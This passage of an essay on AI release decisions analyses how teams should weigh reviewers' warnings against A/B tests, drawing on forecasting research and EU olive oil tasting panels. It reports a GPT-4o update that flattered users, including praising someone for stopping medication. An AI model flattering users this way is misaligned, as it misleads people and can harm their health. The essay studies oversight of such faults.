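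The hiring study was not an experiment, and the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The researchers also caution that judgement may be worth more in skilled work. More important for release decisions, the hiring test predicted how long people would stay, which was what the firms wanted to know. An A/B test predicts what users will like, but reviewers who object to flattery are making a claim about something else. They would be much more like the hiring managers if they still insisted that the model flattered people after a well-proven sycophancy test had found nothing.

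### Broken legs and sales forecasts

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, and his example became known as the broken-leg case. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should disregard that prediction. The injury is easy to verify, nearly decisive, and too rare to have been built into the formula.

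A release team can apply the same standard. If a reviewer discovers that the A/B test used an earlier build without the new memory feature, even a good result is weak evidence about the version due for launch. A transcript in which the candidate model congratulates someone for stopping their medication is also easy to verify, and few A/B tests would include enough such conversations to affect the result. The transcript proves that the fault can occur, and staff can rerun the prompt to find out how often it does. A reviewer's remark that "it feels off" does not yet count as a broken leg. People see broken legs too readily, as the hiring managers probably did.

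Some of the best evidence on which overrides help comes from sales forecasting, where many companies produce forecasts with software and let their planners adjust them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

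An earlier paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives figures for the three manufacturers, the companies that benefited. Downward adjustments cut the average error from 46.9% to 26.6%. Upward adjustments raised the average error from 29.1% to 39.6% but slightly reduced the median error, so a minority of very bad adjustments caused much of the increase. The larger half of the upward adjustments were in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%.

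Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large adjustments only when they have solid information, such as news of a coming promotion, because senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small adjustments to show that they were doing their job.

When a reviewer raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 8% after a slightly odd conversation, the change may mean little. A reviewer who says 60% and attaches ten transcripts deserves much more attention. But a dramatic warning is a sign of good information only if reviewers lose something by being wrong. If nobody scores their predictions, a reviewer can predict disaster before every launch and face no consequences for being wrong.

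The planners' upward adjustments were probably worse because colleagues in sales and marketing had encouraged too much hope about promotions. A launch team that has worked on an update for months may also be too hopeful, which is a reason to be more sceptical of its reassurances than of a reviewer's objection. But the comparison is limited, because a reviewer's job is to find bad news and the planners' was not, and a reviewer may feel that a report without any objections looks lazy. The panel's own rate of false alarms is a better guide.

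### When intuition is reliable

Some experts have intuitions worth acting on before they can explain them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests were positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. These signs became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

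Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree, since Klein came from a school of researchers who admired experts and Kahneman from a rival school that was sceptical of them. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that have a stable connection with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and chess players meet these conditions, but stockbrokers and long-term political forecasters do not.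 An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Expertise is also patchy. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider this normal, and neither the experts nor the people around them can easily tell where the skill ends.

Reviewers of AI models meet the first condition for some judgements. They can see from a reply whether it flatters the user, and the signs of flattery probably change little from one version to the next. The consequences are harder to foresee because they depend on who the users are and what happens after the conversation, which a reviewer cannot see. The cues may also shift as models change. For example, restating the question might accompany weak reasoning in one version and careful reasoning in the next.

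The second condition is harder to meet. Major launches are infrequent, complaints may take weeks to arrive, and each update contains so many changes that a reviewer may never learn which one caused the problem. Reviewers also get no user feedback on versions that were blocked.

An A/B test gives quick, clear feedback, but it measures which version users prefer, not whether that version flatters them. Kahneman and Klein call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from their experience in it. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer who decided that a warning about flattery was a mistake because users voted for the flattering version would gradually learn to approve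 flattery.

Practice with planted faults gives quicker and clearer feedback. Reviewers who have practised this way and scored well on models new to them have earned some trust when they report flattery they cannot yet describe precisely. Someone should still question them about particular conversations, as the researchers did with the nurses.

The same practice would not teach reviewers to predict whether users will leave, whether the press will take an interest or how many people will come to harm. The log should therefore have a separate score for each kind of claim. If a panel has a likelihood ratio of 7 for detecting flattery and about 1 for predicting that users will leave, its warning that users will leave should not change the release team's estimate.

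## A tasting panel with a legal veto

In the EU, an olive oil can pass every chemical test for the "extra virgin" grade and sell well, but still lose the label if a trained panel finds that it tastes rancid. The tasters take regular tests of their accuracy. No other food has to pass a tasting under EU law, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026).

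The panel can veto a claim on a label, but not the sale. If it downgrades an extra virgin oil to "virgin", the producer can still bottle the oil and sell it for less. Oil in the lowest grade, "lampante", must be refined first.

The International Olive Council, the intergovernmental body that developed the method, adopted it in 1987, and it became part of EU law in 1991. People soon complained that panels contradicted one another. In 1992 the council decided to redesign the method to focus on defects and fruitiness, and it later added statistics that one taster's unusual scores can't distort.

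### How a panel grades an oil

The current version, the International Olive Council's *Sensory Analysis of Olive Oil* (2024), requires 8 to 12 tasters for each test. They work silently in booths, with coded glasses of oil warmed to 28°C. They taste at most four oils in a session and 12 in a day, because their senses tire. The panel leader trains them and prepares the samples, but must not reveal his or her opinion of an oil to them.

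The score sheet has a 10-centimetre line for each attribute, on which tasters mark how strong it is. They do not record how much they like the oil. Five lines are for common defects: fusty or muddy, musty or earthy, winey or vinegary, frostbitten, and rancid. A sixth is for any other defect, such as a metallic or burnt taste. The last three are for fruitiness, bitterness and pungency, which the council regards as good qualities.

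The definitions of most defects include a cause. Mustiness, for example, comes from mould on olives stored damp for several days, and a cucumber flavour comes from sealing oil for too long, particularly in tins. A producer who loses the label therefore has a good idea of what went wrong.

The panel leader works out the median score for each attribute. Two of these medians determine the grade:

| Grade | Median of the strongest defect | Median for fruitiness |
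|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | Above 0.0 |
| Virgin | Above 0.0, up to 3.5 | Above 0.0 |
| Ordinary virgin | Above 3.5, up to 6.0 | Any |
| Ordinary virgin | Up to 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Lampante | Above 6.0 | Any |

The EU uses the council's tasting method but sets its own grade limits. It has no "ordinary" grade, so it classes an oil with a defect median above 3.5 as lampante.

The panel can veto an oil for its defects, but bitterness and pungency don't affect the grade. At the producer's request, the panel leader can certify an oil as "mild" if its median bitterness and pungency are both 2.0 or less, or its fruitiness as "robust" if the median for fruitiness is above 6.0.

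One sensitive taster can't disqualify an oil from the extra virgin grade. On a panel of nine, at least five people have to report the same defect before the defect's median score rises above zero. If four taste rancidity and four others taste mustiness, both medians are zero and the oil counts as extra virgin, even though eight of the nine found something wrong. A panel leader who noticed such odd scores could ask the tasters to repeat the test.

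The method also includes a check on how far the tasters agree. The leader calculates the robust coefficient of variation (CVr) for the attributes that decide the grade:

s* = 1.25 × IQR / (1.35 × √N)

CVr = 100 × s* / median

N is the number of tasters, and IQR is the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their scores. If the CVr is above 20%, the leader must repeat the tasting in another session. A panel that often exceeds this limit should have more training.

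### One oil from scores to grade

In this invented example, a bottler has labelled an oil extra virgin, and its chemistry is fine. Nine tasters give it these scores, with zeros for every other defect:

| Taster | Rancid | Musty | Fruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
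| 8 | 1.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

The rancidity scores, in order, are 0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.5. The median is the fifth score, 2.1. With nine tasters, the quartiles under the council's percentile rule are the third and seventh scores, so the IQR is 2.6 − 1.8, or 0.8. So s* is 1.25 × 0.8 / (1.35 × 3), or about 0.25, and the CVr is about 12%.

The median for fruitiness is 3.5, with a CVr of about 8%. Mustiness has a median of zero because only two people noticed it. Both CVrs are below 20%, so the result stands. The oil is fruity but has a defect median between 0.0 and 3.5, which makes it virgin.

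If taster 5 had given the oil 9.0 for rancidity, the average would have risen from 2.1 to 2.7, but the median would have stayed at 2.1.

A fainter defect is much harder to grade. If the nine scores for rancidity were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the median would be 0.6 and the CVr about 51%, so the leader would have to repeat the tasting. If the person who gave 0.6 tasted no rancidity the second time and the others gave the same scores, the median would be 0.0 and the oil would be extra virgin.

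The CVr is undefined for a median of zero, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A five-to-four verdict in the oil's favour would therefore stand, although the same split against it leads to another session. The method has no rule for an oil that fails the check again.

### A second opinion

A producer who loses the label can appeal. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2022), the authorities must then have two other approved panels assess the oil. At least one must come from the member state where the oil was produced. If the oil comes from outside the EU, neither can be the panel that rejected it.

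Both panels have to confirm the grade on the label, or the producer loses and pays for the tests. Within a panel, five of nine tasters must agree that an oil is rancid, but the two panels don't have to find the same defect. One can reject the oil as rancid and the other as musty.

Each appeal panel tastes the oil in two separate sessions, and the results have to match closely enough. The council's test for this is

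Eₙ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two medians and each U is 1.96 times the s* for that session. Eₙ must not exceed 1. In the worked example, U is about 0.48. A second session with a median of 2.6 and the same spread would give an Eₙ of 0.73, and the panel would report the average of the two medians. A second median of 3.0 would give 1.3, and the panel would have to taste the oil twice more.

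Appeals protect good oils well. If any one panel would confirm a sound oil 90% of the time, the first panel wrongly rejects 10% of such oils. Both appeal panels then confirm 81% of those, so only 1.9% lose the label. Appeals also let few faulty oils through. If each panel would pass a faulty oil 10% of the time, the right to appeal raises its overall chance of passing only to 10.9%. But an oil that each panel would pass half the time still loses three appeals in four.

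These figures assume that the panels make independent mistakes and that every rejected producer appeals. The procedure also allows appeals only against a rejection. If the first panel confirms the label, a buyer who thinks the oil is rancid can't use this procedure to challenge it.

Since 2024 the EU has also treated it as ordinary non-compliance when an extra virgin olive oil fails a tasting, unless authorities suspect deliberate deception. This matters to bottlers, who resent the suggestion that a downgrade makes them frauds.

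### What buyers like

None of the appeal panels will ask whether customers enjoy the oil, and many customers enjoy oils that a panel would reject. In a 2011 study by the sensory scientists Claudia Delgado and Jean-Xavier Guinard, 110 olive oil consumers in Northern California rated 22 commercial oils labelled extra virgin, half of them imported. UC Davis' *Olive oil study shows some consumers like it rancid* reports that 74% of the consumers disliked the oils that experts considered high quality, which were bitter, pungent and free of defects. About 44% liked oils with rancid flavours.

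The second figure is more awkward for the panels, because a rancid oil can't be labeled extra virgin and almost half of these consumers liked rancidity. An extra virgin oil doesn't have to be bitter or pungent, so people who dislike those qualities can buy a mild one. The consumers did agree with the experts about fruitiness, the one good quality that an extra virgin oil must have.

Guinard's explanation was that people learn to like smells through exposure. He suspected that those who liked the defective oils were used to them because many imported oils were already rancid. According to the same press release, an earlier study by the university's Olive Center found that 69% of the oils marketed as extra virgin in the United States did not meet the standard. Delgado and Guinard also compared olive oil with speciality beer and coffee, whose bitterness people often dislike at first.

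This is plausible, but the reported results don't test it. A better test would be to give people fresh oil for several months and see whether they stop liking rancid oil. If exposure explains why people like rancid oil, it probably explains experts' taste too, since they have spent years learning to value bitterness and recoil from rancidity.

But an extra virgin label is supposed to mean that the oil is free of taste defects. The panel checks that claim. A customer may enjoy a slightly rancid oil and still have paid extra for something they did not get. The Norwegian experts' objections to doughy cheese don't have this justification, unless customers understood the grade as a promise of firmness.

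People who have only used flattering chatbots may similarly come to think of flattery as normal helpfulness, and their votes would then partly reflect what developers had already given them.

### How well panels agree

A veto is hard to defend if the result depends on which panel tastes the oil. In *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels* (Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues, 2020), six panels from six countries assessed 334 commercial oils over two harvest years. An oil counted as reliably classified if at least four panels agreed on its grade and main defect, or just on its grade if it had no defect.

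At first, 289 oils (87%) met this standard. The panels then practised on reference oils and tasted the other 45 again, without being told what they had disagreed about. This brought the total to 329 (98.5%).

The final figure overstates how consistent a producer would find the panels. When four of six panels agree, up to a third disagree, and a producer's oil initially goes to only one panel. The panels also had help that they wouldn't normally get before a second tasting. Several of the researchers worked at the institutions whose panels they were assessing.

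In the second year, each panel unknowingly tasted three of the oils twice. Of the 18 pairs of results, 14 were within the council's limits. The panels as a group gave each oil the same grade both times, but they named a different main defect the second time for both defective oils. They called one fusty and then rancid, and the other briny and then winey. The researchers think these oils had several defects of similar strength. If so, tasters can reliably detect that an oil is faulty and still disagree about what to call the fault.

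In *Panel test and chemical analyses of commercial olive oils*, Circi, Capitani and colleagues (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion. A certification company had bought 16 oils in Italy and Miami and sent them to nine laboratories recognised by the council, with eight panels assigned to each oil. The panels did not all agree on any of the oils. The Sicilian panel rated 15 of the 16 as extra virgin, while the Greek panel gave only one that rating.

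One of the Miami oils illustrates the veto. All five laboratories that analysed its chemistry graded it extra virgin, but seven of the eight panels graded it only virgin. Another oil also passed as extra virgin on its chemistry, but one panel graded it extra virgin, five graded it virgin and two graded it lampante, so its final grade would have depended on which panel tasted it.

Circi and colleagues concluded that panels work well for excellent oils, but that their results are not reproducible enough to decide the legal grade of ordinary commercial ones. Most of the oils they tested were close to the legal limit for fatty acid ethyl esters, compounds that form when poor olives ferment, so they were probably harder to grade than average. Barbieri and colleagues deliberately collected a mixture of good, middling and bad oils, some of which must have been easy to grade.

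Much of the disagreement in the smaller study came from two panels. At least two-thirds of the panels agreed on the grade of only 4 of the 16 oils, but without the Sicilian and Greek panels that number rises to 13. Removing the most extreme results always improves agreement, so this doesn't show that the other seven panels were right. But shared reference oils can correct consistent leniency or strictness.

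### The industry's complaint

Spanish bottlers and exporters, who lose money when an oil loses its label, have argued hardest against the panels. Two of their associations, Anierac and Asoliva, commissioned a study from the accountancy firm PwC. eComercio Agrario's *El panel test en la categorización de los aceites de oliva virgen* dates the commission to 2013 and reports that the bottlers wanted to show that the method was subjective. PwC used 500 samples and 15 official panels.

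Dawson's *Row in Spain Over Tasting Panels Heats Up* reports that PwC found 30% variability in how different panels graded extra virgin oils. One panel graded an oil virgin and later graded the same oil extra virgin. PwC recommended replacing the panels with chemical tests. Even its clients thought this went too far, and Asoliva's director said the industry objected to how the panel test was applied, not to the test itself.

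A more recent estimate comes from Vilcon, an agribusiness consultancy. Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain* reports that a notary prepared 36 coded samples for 28 laboratories. Of the 33 with official extra virgin status, seven were graded virgin. Vilcon applied this result to Spain's production and calculated that growers had lost €1.148 billion in ten years.

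That number is unreliable. Seven out of 33 is 21%, but with so few samples the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 38%, even if the samples were representative. Some of the downgrades may have been correct, because the oil could have deteriorated or been graded too high on its first certificate. Vilcon also counted only losses. When a panel mistakenly passes a virgin oil as extra virgin, the producer gains and the buyer overpays. With only three samples from lower grades, the study could show little about how often this happens.

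Olive Oil Times does not report who paid for the study. Vilcon's chief executive, Juan Vilar, also has a consultancy that has produced research for Agromillora, an olive plant supplier. His commercial interest in the sector is a reason to want the full data, though it doesn't make the result wrong. More usefully, the study found that panels agreed almost completely on clean, very fruity oils but downgraded oils near the lower limit of extra virgin in nearly half of their assessments. This fits what Circi and colleagues found.

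Farming associations, olive oil producers and a group of olive-growing municipalities signed a manifesto defending the panels in Jaén, the centre of Spanish production. They argued that tasting distinguishes grades that chemistry can't, that the method keeps improving, and that the exporters had no objective evidence of legal uncertainty. Asoliva's director replied that producers find it easy to praise the panels because they don't sell the bottled oil and so take none of the risk. He also pointed out that the exporters had at least commissioned studies, while the manifesto offered no data.

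The European Court of Auditors provides better evidence for the defence than the manifesto did. It found that tasting panels detect most of the non-compliant olive oil that member states find, and that most of these cases are linked to oil deteriorating over time. Without the panels, much of this oil would presumably keep its label. Some of these findings may be false alarms, but most are probably correct.

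Chemical tests have borderline cases too. In the study by Circi and colleagues, laboratories disagreed about the chemical grade of 4 of the 16 oils. For one oil, measurements of ethyl esters ranged from 30 to 38 milligrams per kilogram, where the limit is 35. The council has claimed that even in the early years the panels' margins of error were the same as those of many chemical methods, but in this study the chemists agreed far more often than the tasters.

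Some in the industry have asked for an official tasting before bottling, whose result would be legally valid for a year. This would give bottlers certainty, but it would also protect oil that turned rancid after the tasting.

### How laboratories monitor their tasters

If panels differ because some are stricter than others, regular checks should bring them closer together. The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) describe how a laboratory can check its own tasters. At least 9% of the samples should be quality checks, such as hidden repeats. After 6 to 10 repeated oils, the panel leader calculates two numbers for each taster:

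precision number = Σ(first score − second score)² / n

deviation number = Σ(first score − panel median)² / n

Here n is the number of repeated oils. Both results should be 2.0 or less, and a taster who exceeds either limit needs more training.

The two numbers measure different problems. A taster who scores every oil 1.5 points above the panel's median both times has a perfect precision number of 0 but a deviation number of 2.25. The limits are fairly generous. Someone whose two scores for the same oil always differ by 1.4 points has a precision number of 1.96 and passes, although two such scores could be 2.8 and 4.2, which are on opposite sides of the limit for virgin oil. Using the panel's median reduces the effect of many such errors.

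Neither number measures a bias that the whole panel shares. To detect one, laboratories should taste a reference oil with a known score at least once a month. If no certified oil is available, they can use leftover oil from the council's proficiency tests, or an oil that at least three accredited panels have assessed. When a panel finds a defect in a reference oil known to be extra virgin, something is wrong with the panel's procedure.

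The leader charts the results to catch gradual drift. For example, five consecutive deviation numbers between 1 and 2 are a warning, even though each is acceptable on its own.

The guidelines let the panel leader choose which procedures to use, and that choice can determine whether a taster counts as competent. In one of the council's own examples, a taster scores three reference oils, and the leader may judge the scores by either of two criteria. Under the first, the taster is competent because each score is within two standard deviations of the known value. Under the second, which is stricter and based on confidence limits, only one of the three scores is acceptable and the same taster fails.

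Outside checks limit this freedom. The council runs annual proficiency tests for the laboratories it recognises, and an EU panel keeps its approval only if it does well enough in a yearly review by its member state.

### What makes the veto contestable

A producer who thinks the panel is wrong can dispute specific findings, because the panel has named a defect, scored it and compared the score with a published limit. The panel has also had to show that its tasters agreed, and other panels can repeat the test. AI reviewers meet some of these conditions in part and others not at all.

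OpenAI's reviewers reported that HH felt off, but an olive oil panel could not downgrade an oil for that reason. A behaviour specification names some faults, including sycophancy, but it doesn't usually come with a scale or reference examples. Developers can add these, as in the scale for unearned praise. But they should be careful about ignoring every warning that doesn't name a fault, because the repeated oils suggest that people can detect a fault more reliably than they can name it. The "other" line on the tasters' score sheet is a useful compromise, because a defect that is not on the list still counts if at least half the panel reports it.

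Numerical limits are harder to copy. An extra virgin oil can have a defect median of zero because a well-mixed batch tastes the same in every glass. A model's replies vary with the prompt, and any model will flatter someone eventually, so a limit has to apply to a rate or an average over an agreed set of conversations. A developer would also have to set its limits in advance, just as the olive oil limits existed before anyone tasted the disputed oil.

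The tasting panel's consistency check is the easiest part to borrow. A launch team can give reviewers the same transcript twice without telling them, and transcripts don't spoil in storage as reference oils do. Informal testing of the kind OpenAI described has no such check, so the team can't tell whether the reviewers would object again a week later.

AI review has no comparable appeal process. An oil producer can appeal to another panel with a different leader and different tasters, often in a different country, and the council recognises more than 100 panels. OpenAI decided for itself how much weight to give its own reviewers' doubts about HH. A second panel of colleagues would help somewhat if its members had not heard the first panel's opinion, but they might still have the same habits and work for the same employer.

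The olive oil rules protect the tasters as well as the producer. A bottler can challenge the tasters' finding with another tasting, but not with sales figures or a survey of happy customers. OpenAI's reviewers had no similar rule to prevent a good A/B result from overriding their judgment.

An oil that the panel wrongly rejects can still be sold as virgin, but a rejected model update may not reach anyone unless the developer offers it as an optional version. A mistaken veto can therefore deprive users of every improvement in the update.

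## When a concern should stop a release

If a release team stops every update its reviewers dislike, it will withhold many good ones, but if it never stops any, it will eventually release another update like HH. How strong a warning must be to stop a release depends on which mistake is worse, and by how much.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a version has a serious fault, D the cost of delaying a sound version, and L the loss from releasing a faulty one. D and L must be in the same unit, which could be money or a rough score for benefit and harm to users. A hold wastes D if the version is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. A release loses L if the version is faulty, so its expected cost is p × L. Holding is cheaper when

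p × L > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (D + L)

The formula leaves out the delay to a faulty version, because engineers would need that time to repair it anyway.

If releasing a version with a serious fault would do ten times as much harm as delaying a sound one, a hold is justified when the chance of a serious fault is above 1/11, or about 9%. A version flagged by the panel that flags 10% of sound updates has a 27% chance of a serious fault, so it should be held. For the panel that flags 40% of sound updates, the chance is 8%, which is too low to justify a hold. If releasing a faulty version would do only twice as much harm as delaying a sound one, the threshold rises to 33%, and neither panel's warning is enough to justify a hold.

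Few teams can put a number on L, but they can work out how large it would have to be to justify a hold. At a 27% risk, a hold is worthwhile if L is more than 2.7 times D. At 8%, L has to be about 11 times D. Colleagues who disagree about whether releasing a model that flatters users is five or fifty times as bad as a delay can agree to hold at 27%, because both estimates are above 2.7.

D is high when an update repairs a fault that is already hurting people, and it grows with the length of the delay. L depends on how many people use the model, how badly the fault affects them, and how long it takes someone to notice and reverse it. OpenAI was updating GPT‑4o every few months, so users would have lost little by waiting another week for HH, while a flattering model would reach hundreds of millions of people. L was probably more than ten times D. At that ratio, even the 16% risk in the earlier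 example of vague unease would justify holding the release.

### Pausing for a short test

The formula compares an immediate release with a long delay, but a team can often do better by pausing for a few days to test the concern. Suppose a sycophancy test costs 0.1D in delay, detects 90% of faulty versions and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The team releases the version if it passes and holds it if it fails. The expected cost is

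0.1D + p × 0.1 × L + (1 − p) × 0.1 × D

The table compares this with the alternatives, using unrounded probabilities.

| Probability of a fault | L | Release now | Hold without testing | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10D | 2.69D | 0.73D | 0.44D |
| 27% | 2D | 0.54D | 0.73D | 0.23D |
| 8% | 10D | 0.84D | 0.92D | 0.28D |
| 8% | 2D | 0.17D | 0.92D | 0.21D |
| 1.7% (no flag) | 10D | 0.17D | 0.98D | 0.22D |

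Testing is the best option in the first three rows, although the threshold supported immediate release in two of them. A warning too weak to justify a month's delay may therefore justify a three-day one. In the last two rows, the risk is low enough to release the model without waiting.

A test is worth waiting for only if the result could change the decision. If the risk of a fault is 27% and L is twice D, a pass lowers the risk to about 4% and a fail raises it to 77%, which puts the two results on either side of the 33% threshold. Another A/B test would waste time if flattering versions win as often as sound ones. Holding the release with no test planned would also waste time, since the team would face the same choice a week later.

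If the sycophancy test runs alongside checks the developer does anyway, it adds no delay. The expected loss in the last row then falls from 0.22D to 0.12D, so the test is worthwhile even when no reviewer has objected.

### Advice, weighted scores, holds and vetoes

A company can give its reviewers' warnings four kinds of influence. In the weakest, the reviewers advise and an executive decides. This suits objections about taste, and it lets the executive consider things the reviewers may not know, such as how urgently users need a fix. But the executive then has to weigh a vague impression against precise figures, often at a meeting where most people want to launch. OpenAI favored the figures over its reviewers' impression when it released HH. This arrangement also leaves nobody responsible for checking whether the warning was right.

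A company can instead combine all the evidence in a weighted score. This treats similar cases alike, which people often fail to do, but it lets a high mark on one measure make up for a terrible mark on another. Suppose user preference counts for 50%, offline evaluations for 30% and the expert panel for 20%. The current version has marks of 60, 80 and 80, which give a weighted score of 70. A candidate that flatters users gets 90, 90 and 20, which give 76, so the company releases it. A minimum mark for each measure would prevent this, but it would in effect give the panel a veto.

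Under a hold rule, a warning that meets certain conditions stops the release until someone has tested the concern. A false alarm causes only a short delay. The rule fails if the test measures the wrong thing, or if holds are so common that staff treat them as a formality. At a company that makes five updates a year, the panel that flags 10% of sound updates would hold 13% of all updates, or about one every 18 months. The panel that flags 40% of sound updates would cause two holds a year.

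A veto protects reviewers best from launch pressure, because no A/B result can overturn it. It also makes every false alarm more damaging, since nobody can correct a mistake without an appeal like the one open to olive oil producers. Reviewers who know their objection is final may also keep smaller doubts to themselves.

The earlier example of 1,000 updates can illustrate the downsides of these rules. The better panel flags 35 of the 50 faulty updates and 95 of the 950 sound ones, and the hold uses the test described above. The weighted score is left out because its downsides depend on the weights.

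| Response to a flag | Total cost if L = 10D | Total cost if L = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Executives always overrule it | 500D | 100D |
| Hold and test | 208D | 60D |
| Veto | 245D | 125D |

When L is twice D, a veto is worse than ignoring the reviewers completely. A veto may do more harm than the table shows, because a vetoed update may never reach users.

The hold's advantage depends on a good test. If the test detected only half of the flagged faults, the hold would cost 348D when L is ten times D, and a veto would be better. It is probably best to use a hold for most named concerns and a veto for a short list, agreed in advance, of severe faults that the company can't yet test for reliably. Reviewers can keep advising on matters of taste.

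### What makes a warning strong

Agreement between reviewers strengthens a warning if they reached their views separately. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had a Slack channel for discussing sycophancy. Such discussion is a good way to work out what is wrong with a model, but opinions that colleagues formed together there would count as one warning.

A fault that a reviewer can name and reproduce is better evidence than unease. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious problem was 51% when a reviewer named a fault and about 16% when a reviewer felt only vague unease. When L is twice D, only the named fault passes the 33% threshold. A model can produce one bad reply by chance, so a colleague should try to reproduce the fault by running the same prompts several times and then trying new ones of the same kind.

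The case for stopping a release is also stronger if the fault breaches the behaviour specification, because the company has already decided that it does not want the behaviour. The remaining dispute is about how often it occurs.

The team should also ask whether the A/B test would have come out differently if the reviewer were right. If the reviewer says the new version breaks code, programmers would have noticed, so a good result among them is strong evidence against the complaint. If the reviewer says it flatters users, a good result is little evidence either way.

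Severity works differently, because it lowers the threshold without making the fault any more likely. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 3% chance that a version will encourage people to stop taking their medication. If L is 50 times D, the threshold is about 2% and the team should hold the release. Another reviewer may be 60% sure that the jokes have become weak, but if L is only half of D, the threshold is 67% and this concern should not stop the release. The team should therefore not require the same level of proof from both reviewers.

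### Running a hold

One reviewer should be able to hold a release by naming a fault and attaching transcripts that a colleague has reproduced. When reviewers are uneasy but can't yet say why, a company could require that two of them formed the same impression separately, and give them two days to identify what they noticed. The bar should be lower for severe harms, where a single alarming transcript may be enough.

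Before testing starts, the reviewer and the launch team should agree on a test and on the result that would settle the matter. If the concern is unearned praise, they could have the panel score 40 new transcripts from each version and lift the hold if the candidate's average is less than one point higher.

They also need a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the hold lapses automatically, the launch team can wait it out, but if it lasts until the reviewers are satisfied, it becomes a veto. One solution is to keep the hold in place until the test result arrives and make the launch team responsible for getting the test done, though someone else should score it. The people who most want to launch then have a reason to hurry.

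The person who decides whether to lift the hold should not be responsible for the launch date or sit on the panel, whose members have already taken a position. This person compares the test result with the agreed limit. A version that fails goes back to the engineers, and the repaired version goes through the same test. If the result is unclear, the team can update p and compare it with the threshold again. The chief executive can still release the version despite the result, but should give signed, written reasons.

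The record of a hold should include:

- the exact build and system prompt
- the reviewer's concern, stated probability and transcripts
- the test and the agreed limit
- the result
- who made the decision, and why
- what happened in the 90 days after release

With such a record of HH, OpenAI and its employees could hardly have given different accounts of what the reviewers had said.

### Launch pressure

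Reviewers may hesitate to stop a release when colleagues have targets to meet. In October 2025, six months after HH, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by year-end. A reviewer who held back a popular update that autumn would have been asking colleagues to risk missing that goal.

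It also matters who manages the reviewers. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, describes an August 2025 staff memo announcing that Model Behavior, a team of about 14 researchers, would join the larger Post Training team. Post Training improves models after their initial training, so the reviewers began reporting to the person whose team produces the updates, and an objection from them now delays their own manager's work. This doesn't prove that anyone has silenced them, and the new arrangement may help them get faults fixed early.

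OpenAI's safety teams have had similar changes. The Next Web reports that in 2026 OpenAI put them under a new vice president of research and safety, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. It later broke up its preparedness team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. These teams deal with different risks from the ones a vibe check looks for, but the same question applies to their independence.

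A company can protect its reviewers by having them report to a manager who isn't judged on launches or usage. It can withhold the launch date and the A/B results until they have entered their scores, and reward them for accurate forecasts regardless of the number of holds. It can also leave a spare week before every planned launch. A short hold then does almost no harm, which lowers D and therefore the level of suspicion needed to justify one.

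### Gradual rollout and rollback

Some people would argue that none of this is necessary, because a company can release a new version to 1% of users, watch what happens, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, writing in its post-mortem on HH that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. Being able to reverse a release quickly does reduce L, which raises the threshold for a hold. For a minor fault such as an ugly table format, rolling back the release is clearly better than spending a week arguing about it beforehand.

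But rollback works only if someone notices the fault. HH's A/B test was already a small release, and its results were favourable. Expanding the release to 1% and then 10% of users would have produced the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error. Public complaints raised the alarm once everyone had the new version. GG's fault was apparently less obvious, since GG stayed in service for a month.

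A faulty model can also harm people before anyone notices. In April 2025, even a 1% release of ChatGPT would have reached 5 million people a week, so a fault that harmed an extra 0.1% of them would have affected 5,000 people. HH was in use for about five days. Restoring the old model doesn't undo the harm if someone has already stopped taking their medication or sent an angry message to their partner.

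### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

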